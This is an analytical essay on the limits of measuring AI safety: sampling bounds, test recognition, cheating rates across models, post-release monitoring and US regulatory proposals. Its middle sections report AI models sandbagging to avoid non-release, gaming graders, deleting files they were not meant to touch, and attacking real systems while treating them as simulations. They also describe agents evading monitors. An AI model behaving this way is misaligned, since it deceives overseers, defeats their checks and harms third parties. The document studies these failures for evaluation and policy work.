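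Their results don't prove that conduct has no general measure. Weak correlations may come from badly made tests, or from using one word for several different things. The benchmarks all used single exchanges in text, so the study did not cover agents like the one that pays suppliers. The contrast with capability is probably somewhat exaggerated too, because the open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, almost any two capability tests will rank the models similarly. The correlation would probably be weaker among frontier models alone, as CAISI's mixed results for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest.

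There is also some evidence that behaviour can spread between settings. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Something in the model evidently linked the two kinds of behaviour. But an evaluator who saw a good answer to one of these questions could not have inferred that the model's code was safe.

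For now, the psychometric reply works for capability but not for trustworthiness. If a model does well on several hard mathematics tests, an evaluator can reasonably expect it to do well on another. But its refusal to help with a weapon is little evidence of whether it treats job applicants fairly or reports its own mistakes. A trustworthiness claim therefore has to specify the behaviour and the setting, and each combination needs its own evidence. This is slower than computing an index, but it is possible. For example, how often an agent reports checks it did not make on invoices like last year's is a defined quantity, although it may be difficult to measure.

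### Disputes that data can't settle

People may disagree about a property because it is hard to measure or for other reasons. One test is whether a complete and accurate record of everything the model did, and what happened as a result, would end the disagreement. If it would, the problem is one of measurement. Such a record would show exactly how often the payments agent made a false report, so that property is well defined even if nobody can measure it yet.

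COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is a case where the record would not be enough. Jacobs and Wallach recount how an investigation by Julia Angwin and colleagues found that the tool wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Made-up figures show how both can be right:

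| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants with a high-risk score | 50 | 20 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| High-risk defendants who do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Share of all non-reoffenders with a high-risk score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high score means an 80% chance of reoffending in either group, but people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get one as those in the other group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can equalise both the meaning of a score and the rates of error. More data would make the percentages more precise, but choosing between the two definitions of fairness would still depend on people's values.

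Other gaps in definition can be closed by convention alone. Wallach and colleagues ask how long a copied passage must be before a model counts as repeating its training data. The threshold might be 30 or 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). Evaluators could agree on a number, as thermometer makers agreed on fixed points, though opposing lawyers in a copyright case would prefer different numbers.

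"Safe" combines all these problems. Desai and colleagues found that models which refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Evaluators can measure both rates, but to combine them into one safety score, somebody has to decide how many chemistry students a model may refuse in order to refuse one poisoner. A university and a police force could weigh the two rates differently even if both had a complete record of what each user did with the answers.

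## What can tests show when harms are rare or the model recognises the test?

Testers can check only a sample of the payments agent's work, even when they are measuring a well-defined property, such as how often the agent makes a false report. That sample can mislead them if it is too small or too unusual to include the failures that matter, or if the agent behaves differently because it recognises the test.

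### The rule of three

If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

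By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. The 0.6% bound for 500 clean invoices came from this rule. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound falls to about one in a thousand. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials if one of them fails.

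A failure rate of one in a million is not a strict standard for a popular chatbot, because at 100 million uses a day it means 100 failures every day. A developer who runs 3,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a rate just under one in a thousand, which would mean nearly 100,000 failures a day. If the true rate is one in a million, 3,000 trials have only a 0.3% chance of producing even one failure, so the developer will almost certainly release the model without having seen an example.

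A large developer can test a model on three million short questions. Three million ten-minute agent tasks would take 500,000 hours, or about three weeks with a thousand copies of the agent running in parallel. If each task took ten hours, a thousand copies would need more than three years, but developers replace their models every few months.

The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only a share $d$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. A reviewer who spots 80% of false reports and finds none in 3,000 trials can claim a rate below one in 800.

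### Trials that are neither independent nor typical

Testers often run many trials by repeating a few scenarios. If 3,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios with 30 runs each, and the model either always fails or never fails in a given scenario, the repeats add no information. The bound is then 3/100, or 3%, instead of 0.1%.

In a 2026 investigation of its own tests, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. According to a later account by Anthropic, these incidents comprised six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But four of the six were runs of one task against one target, and all six came from tasks that the same outside company had built and misconfigured. When Anthropic recreated one of the situations, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take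 a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

The figure of 1 in 23,500 is therefore weak evidence about the models. It probably reflects how rarely the testers had misconfigured a task in this way, and it would be wrong as an estimate for either ordinary use or the next misconfigured task.

Failures often concentrate in unusual situations like this. If a situation makes up 1 in 10,000 uses and the model fails in 1% of them, the overall failure rate is one in a million. A random sample of 3,000 uses has a 74% chance of missing the situation entirely, while a tester who staged it 3,000 times would see about 30 failures. Targeted tests are therefore much more efficient than random ones, as long as the tester thinks of the right situation and can estimate how common it is. Anthropic had not thought to test this one, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality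 and had no permitted solution.

Failures in use may not be independent either, because agents now work in teams and see one another's output. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A tester who runs agents one at a time would miss this spread, and a company might see no failures for weeks and then thousands in a day.

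### An object that responds to the measurement

More trials and better-chosen situations would deal with much of this if a model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere. A steel weight does. Its mass is the same on the balance as off it, and does not depend on who is watching. A capable model can depart from this in three ways:

- Test recognition: the model picks up signs that it is in a test and behaves differently.
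- Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging: the model does worse than it could.
- Scoring by shortcut, also called cheating or reward hacking: the model earns the marks without doing what the tester intended.

Suppose the payments agent would make a false report on 1% of ordinary invoices, but recognises nine staged invoices in ten and is always honest on those. The company will measure a rate of 0.1%. If the agent recognises every staged invoice, the company will measure a rate of zero, however many it stages. This error is systematic, and the company has no known true rate to check its measurement against.

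In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models may well have closed the gap with people.

There is evidence that some models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Bronson Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that models broke the rules less when they were aware of being tested, so they could not rule out that part of the improvement came from recognition. In one scenario, o3 deliberately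 answered some questions wrongly after it came across a document indicating that a model with too high a score in chemistry might not be released.

### How often models cheat

CAISI searched its past test records for shortcuts taken by models. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a December 2025 write-up by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. It distinguishes two types. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer during the test, rather than having seen it in training, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough of a hacking challenge. In grader gaming, the model satisfies the scoring software without doing the task, for instance by disabling the checks that its program fails.

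On two public benchmarks, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, each kind of cheating produced successful solutions in only 0.1% to 0.3% of the records, much less than the usual sampling error. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where models have to exploit a known software vulnerability, the share was 4.8% because some models crashed the server instead. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. A crash would be a valid solution if the test were whether a model can take a website offline.

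All these figures are lower bounds. People confirmed every case, but NIST warns that its search tool may have missed others. It also warns that the benchmarks did not all cover the same models. NIST points out that reading a few transcripts is no substitute for a systematic search. A reviewer who reads 20 transcripts has a 37% chance of seeing no cheating if the model cheats in 4.8% of runs, and a 96% chance if it cheats in 0.2%.

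UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers attempts as well as successes. AISI had a language model review complete records of hacking tests and label any action outside the rules. Every model tested attempted to cheat some of the time, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules.

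Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company used 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

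| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Smaller differences are less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each rate is also an average over scenarios, so, like average accuracy, it doesn't show how the cheating is spread across them. A rate of 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them.

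Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models can't have memorised them. A model could still recognise an invented scenario as a test, which could partly explain a low rate.

Counting how often agents cheat is difficult because somebody has to decide what each agent was doing. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by building shortcuts into the tasks whose use software can detect. This makes the count reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts, and a model may find another that the designer never noticed.

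### Goodhart's law and the limits of elicitation

Cheating is one case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, a test score may track honesty well until developers start using it to decide which models to release.

Selection alone can cause this. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a model for honesty and keeps the one with the highest score. If true honesty and the test's error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner will score about 18 points above the average version. Only about half of that lead will come from greater honesty, and the rest will come from test error that happened to favour the winner. The winner is still the best choice on the evidence, but its score overstates how honest it is.

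Training models to pass a test undermines the test more than selecting models by their scores does, because training changes the model in whatever way raises the score, whether or not the tester intended that change. Anthropic has added tests based on the 2026 break-ins to its pre-release checks, but they will stay informative only while nobody trains models specifically to pass them. Anthropic rightly used an evaluation it had kept out of training to check whether its training had reduced one cause of the break-ins.

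Elicitation, the attempt to bring out everything a model can do, has a limit of its own. A model's ability is the best score it could reach with any prompt, tools or extra training. Writing $s(e)$ for its score with set-up $e$, $E$ for all possible set-ups and $T$ for those the evaluator tried,

$$\max_{e \in T} s(e) \;\le\; \max_{e \in E} s(e)$$

so the evaluator only ever finds a lower bound. A model might solve 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 45% with better tools and 60% after some extra training, and someone may find a way to reach 70% a month after its release. One success proves that a model has an ability. A failure proves only that this attempt did not bring it out.

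If a model deliberately underperforms, its true ability is even higher than its score suggests. Cheating can instead push the score above the model's ability. A score is therefore a valid lower bound on ability only after evaluators have excluded results obtained by cheating.

Evaluators can check their elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability and seeing whether a colleague's method recovers it. Such a model is about the closest thing the field has to a reference weight. If the method recovers the ability, that shows it can find abilities hidden in that way, which adds some confidence to a negative result. But the result is still only a lower bound on what the model can do. To claim that a model can't help with an attack, a developer has to argue that nobody is likely to get much more out of it than its own testers did.

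### A real system mistaken for a test

In each of Anthropic's incidents, the model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access. The testers thought they had sealed the environment, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in use.

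Anthropic considers Claude Mythos 5's case the most serious. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a copy. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on.

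Anthropic first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that nothing was real. It later withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote. Its researchers had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with edits that made the evidence that the situation was real clearer. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence without the preceding events, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task.

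Misconfiguration doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate UK AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives milder examples, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

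In follow-up tests that simulated the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have refused on a real system, in which case 30% is too high an estimate of how often they would act harmfully there. Or they might have wrongly concluded that the real system was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. The tests can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

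### Realistic tests and evidence from inside the model

One response is to make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. An evaluator can then check them with Needham and colleagues' method, by asking the model to distinguish the tests from real use. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest that it can't, although the model might recognise signs of a test while working that it doesn't report when asked.

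Realism has practical limits. Real records contain private information, and a test that uses real websites can do real damage, as the incidents showed. Some situations, such as an opportunity to seize control of a company's servers, rarely occur in ordinary use, so even a perfectly staged one may look suspicious to the model. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

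A second reply is to look inside the model for signs that differ from its outward behaviour. If researchers could tell from a model's internal activity that it had recognised a test, they could discard that trial. Anthropic tried such methods on the Mythos 5 incident and found only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable and that the company already bases some monitors on it. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

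A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it is also more likely to mislead. An Anthropic monitor designed to read its models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Other monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen would have caught it.

### Monitoring after release

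The third reply is to keep measuring once people are using the model. At 100 million uses a day, three million uses take about 43 minutes, and they come from the population that matters. The drawback is that any harm has already happened by the time somebody records it.

For failures that are not too rare, random audits deal with both sampling problems. If the payments agent handles 50,000 invoices a year, the company could recheck a random 1% after the agent has finished. Finding no false reports among those 500 would again put an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of false reports, but now for real invoices. The agent couldn't have treated the audited invoices differently, because nobody had chosen them yet. If it behaved better because it expected audits, it would do so on every invoice, which is what the company wants.

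Detecting rarer failures requires automatic monitors, which raise false alarms as the teacher's detector of machine-written essays does, but on a larger scale. A monitor that wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless uses would raise about 100,000 false alarms in 100 million uses. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, its first filter flagged 9.2 million. That was too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them.

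Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the report that NIST numbers AI 800-4, collected the unsolved problems of such monitoring. They held three workshops, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What it checks | Examples of unsolved problems |
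|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too little ground truth; detecting gradual decline |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Logs scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little research on how each changes the other; users ignore surveys |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse it | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
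| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Little tracking of violations of the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it promotes human flourishing | No settled measure of benefit; following open-weight models |

Models may recognise monitoring as well as tests. Under security, Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model could behave well when it detects monitoring and pursue other goals when it does not. Random audits help only if auditors can establish what happened, which is hard outside simple cases like invoices because ground truth is scarce. Checking whether a model's medical advice was honest is much harder than checking whether a bank payment matched an order.

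Other problems affect every category. Developers often can't see what other companies build with their models, and those companies can't see how the models work. Privacy law may prevent either from sharing records. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. Rao and colleagues list these problems without ranking them or offering solutions, and a problem mentioned often at a workshop isn't necessarily the most important.

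Monitoring also requires access to the model's use. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no logs to audit and can't install a monitor. The developer then has to learn about rare failures almost entirely from tests before release or from reports by people who noticed the harm.

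## Should rules for frontier models wait for better measurement?

Legislators have to decide what to require of frontier developers while most of these problems remain unsolved. They could wait for better tests before passing binding rules, or write rules now and accept that nobody can fully check whether a model meets them. People disagree about which to do, though few on either side oppose measurement.

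### The case for measuring first

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST about the AI safety research it might fund. They complained that findings in the field were often self-referential and that researchers disagreed about its scope and definitions. Two months later, the research institute Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), which describes safety methods as contested and lacking in scientific validity, and says it is NIST's task to build agreement on sound ones.

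Bad methods can do more damage in a law than in research, which was the letter's subject. Suppose a law required chatbots to refuse 95% of the harmful requests in a public benchmark. A developer could pass by training on the benchmark, or by making its model refuse anything that mentions chemicals. If researchers later found that the benchmark mostly measured something else, as they did with BBQ, developers would still have to pass it until the legislature changed the law. A law that required a risk assessment without specifying a test would avoid these problems, but a company could then comply by writing a long document, much as the AI RMF lets it record a risk it didn't measure.

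Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured in any safety evaluation and what claims that supports, as biologists do when they read a paper. For AI agents, the answers are often unsatisfactory. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write in a workshop report that many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to systems that act autonomously over time and pursue open-ended goals. A law that specified today's tests could therefore commit regulators to methods designed for an older kind of system.

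In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) proposes a way to improve the tests. He helped set up NIST's AI safety work in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. He compares frontier testing to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, which shows that the chip failed but not which step went wrong. Chip makers measure at every step. Taylor wants CAISI to publish a set of frontier evaluations alongside the government's classified ones, with engineers who work inside the developers' teams. Federal agencies could then limit their purchases to systems that come with evidence of which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty.

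He expects the objection that public tests show attackers what to evade, and answers that the algorithms protecting federal computers are public too. An encryption algorithm can be public because its security depends on a secret key. The comparison works for test methods but not for test questions, because a developer who sees the questions can train a model on them. CAISI could publish its methods and results and keep the questions private, as NIST does in AITE.

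Taylor doesn't recommend waiting. He wants the first public evaluations to start in 2026, in areas such as biodefence and child safety, along with purchasing trials in a few programmes. Agencies may not need new powers for this. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing procurement and performance measurement law already authorises them to evaluate AI systems continuously.

### The case against waiting

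Two papers from 2025 set out the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy". In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that scientific evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn that too high a standard of evidence can lead governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They think regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks of AI. They list 15 goals for this, and find that all seven jurisdictions they examined, including China, the EU and the United States, could do much more.

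Both papers support rules that produce evidence, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, doesn't require anyone to have a valid measure of risk first. It is harder to decide what to do about a risk that remains poorly measured even with such rules. Tobacco is an imperfect guide to that decision, because researchers had strong evidence of harm by 1965 and the industry was disputing it. The tobacco case shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but some demands are reasonable.

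The neglect that Casper and colleagues describe is systematic because some risks are much easier to measure than others. If governments regulate only what they can measure, they will regulate hacking and leave deception unregulated, regardless of which is more dangerous.

A demand for proof also favours whoever doesn't have to provide it. Suppose a rule prohibits models that fail severely in more than 1 in 1,000 uses, and testers see one failure in 1,000 trials. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the rate could be on either side of the limit. The developer can release the model if the government has to prove that the rate is too high, but not if the developer has to prove that it is low enough.

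In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would have let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the draft arguably made it legally harder than before to stop the release of a dangerous model. Under such a rule, officials could hardly ever block a model over a risk that nobody knows how to measure.

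Putting the whole burden of proof on developers is also a problem, because no feasible number of tests can rule out very rare failures. A government could instead decide by calculating how likely the harm must be to justify a rule. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $1 trillion accident pays for itself if that chance would otherwise be above 0.2%. If experts' estimates range from 0.001% to 1%, they don't show whether the rule is worthwhile, and a government that waits is in effect betting that the chance is below 0.2%.

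Waiting also gives models time to change. CAISI's guidance on benchmarks was still a draft in early December 2026, ten months after it came out, and developers had released several generations of models by then. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking them to make government-set safety standards and independent audits mandatory. The groups based their request partly on incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight (ARI, 2026). Such incidents are good evidence that a harm is possible, even if nobody can estimate its rate, but weaker evidence that a particular rule would have prevented it.

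### What Executive Order 14409 does

The US government has already acted on cyber risk. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". NIST's director has only a consulting role. Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask for an assessment and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government choose these partners together, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval.

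The government thus started with the dangerous capability that testers can probably measure best. On paper, a high score has mild enough consequences that an imprecise threshold may not matter much. If officials wrongly designated a harmless model, they would spend a few weeks examining it unnecessarily, which would be a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal from a policy research group, objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so outside experts can't catch errors. It suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the evaluations while the agencies keep the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order has none. The centres have secure facilities and don't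 depend on the developers for money. But they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

The framework may also be less voluntary than the order implies. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes it as a secret system for deciding which models companies can release. The government handed over 132 pages of records after the group Protect Democracy sued, but Marcus found that they revealed very little. If the assessments do control releases, errors have serious consequences and the case for outside checks is much stronger.

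### Safety cases, procedures and limits

Developers and governments have other grounds for trust that seem to depend less on tests. One is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power.

Suppose the company whose agent pays suppliers claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 payments will follow a false report. Its 500 clean tests suggest that the agent makes a false report on fewer than 0.6% of invoices, and its human reviewers catch 99% of the faulty payments that the company plants to test them. If the two rates are independent, the share that gets through is at most

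$$0.006 \times 0.01 = 0.00006$$

or about 1 in 17,000, which supports the claim. But an agent might misreport mainly where reviewers are likely to miss it. If the reviewers catch only 80% of those cases, the limit rises to about 1 in 830 and no longer supports the claim.

The safety case is useful because critics can see which assumption to attack, but it still needs a measurement at each step. The company could avoid some of these measurements by redesigning the system. If the agent has no credentials for payments above $10,000, an engineer can confirm that limit by checking its permissions, without estimating how honest the agent is. Restricting a general-purpose agent this way is harder, because people want it to have broad access.

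The evidence is much weaker for the largest risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside groups could usefully evaluate safety cases, but worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and they can't easily tell whether developers' training just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

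Process requirements are easier to check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House. By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

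Anyone with access to the company's records could check most of these commitments without testing a model. But the pledges are voluntary, and the audits have no deadline for completion. Auditors also need a standard to judge the company against. If they use the company's own minimum standards, a favorable audit shows that the company keeps its promises, but the model's safety depends on what the company promised.

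A precautionary limit restricts something before anyone has shown that it causes harm. For example, a government could cap the computing power used to train a model, and inspectors could enforce the cap by counting chips and reading electricity meters. Somebody still has to choose the number, and it will go out of date. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, then after two years a model trained at the cap can match one that once needed four times as much computing power. The cap would also stop some harmless models. A government that uses a cap to avoid measuring risk has to accept these errors, which is easiest to justify when the harm would be irreversible.

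### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators have often had little time and information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that this can make evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Apollo Research (2026), which does such evaluations, argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internals, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

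In the autumn of 2026, two developers announced access for independent evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

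In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues the point in its title and discusses how to ensure that the results of such access are useful. An evaluator with access to every log of the payments agent's work still has to decide what counts as a false report, choose which logs to read and find out what happened in each case.

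METR's first results show both sides of this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that two researchers spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The evidence was convincing because the control being tested had a clear purpose, and one successful evasion is enough to prove a gap.

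METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* assessed a less definite quantity, how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check the estimate and have to trust METR's judgement on the main points, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic's.

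Independence is a separate problem, because developers choose who evaluates them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and help finance them through voluntary fees from developers. This would reduce auditors' incentive to please their clients, but it wouldn't make their tests valid. The clearinghouse would itself depend on agreed methods, because it would need standards for accrediting auditors.

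### What the pending bills would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies.

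The original FRONTIER Act, from July, included independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Outside experts would judge whether a company's safety framework kept catastrophic risks "within acceptable bounds", according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

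| Bill | What somebody would have to establish | What current methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Whether a safety framework keeps catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds | Check whether a company follows its framework; no settled way to estimate the remaining risk |
| MONITOR Act | Whether to approve a model for release | Show that a model has a dangerous ability; seldom show that it lacks one |
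| SAFE AI Act | Whether a model meets government safety standards | Depends on standards that the government has yet to write |
| SAFE AI Act | Whether capabilities grow within set limits | Estimate growth roughly, on a general index |
| SAFE AI Act | Whether people keep "meaningful human oversight" | Check who can stop the system; no agreed measure of "meaningful" |

The limit on growth is the most original of these requirements, and evaluators could at least try to apply it. CAISI's combined score for GPT-5.5 had a margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If two successive models had that margin and their errors were independent, the margin on the difference between them would be about 40 points. A measured rise of 50 points could then reflect a true rise of anywhere from 10 to 90 points, so a limit of 50 would be hard to enforce. The draft would also allow limits on the inputs to development,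 which inspectors could count more exactly.

The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would need less measurement. They would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a court would have to establish what happened in one case, without estimating how often it happens. But liability works only after the harm, and only when the developer can pay for it.

Evaluators will often be unable to answer the questions in the table, so each bill needs to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. If a regulator must approve a model before its release, it can refuse until the evidence improves, but if it must justify blocking a model, it may have to allow the release.

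Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. The length of task that models can complete would grow about sixfold in that time, even at the seven-month doubling time METR found for 2019 to early 2025. The delay would give CAISI time to develop tests, but the tests would have to work on models much more capable than those available now.

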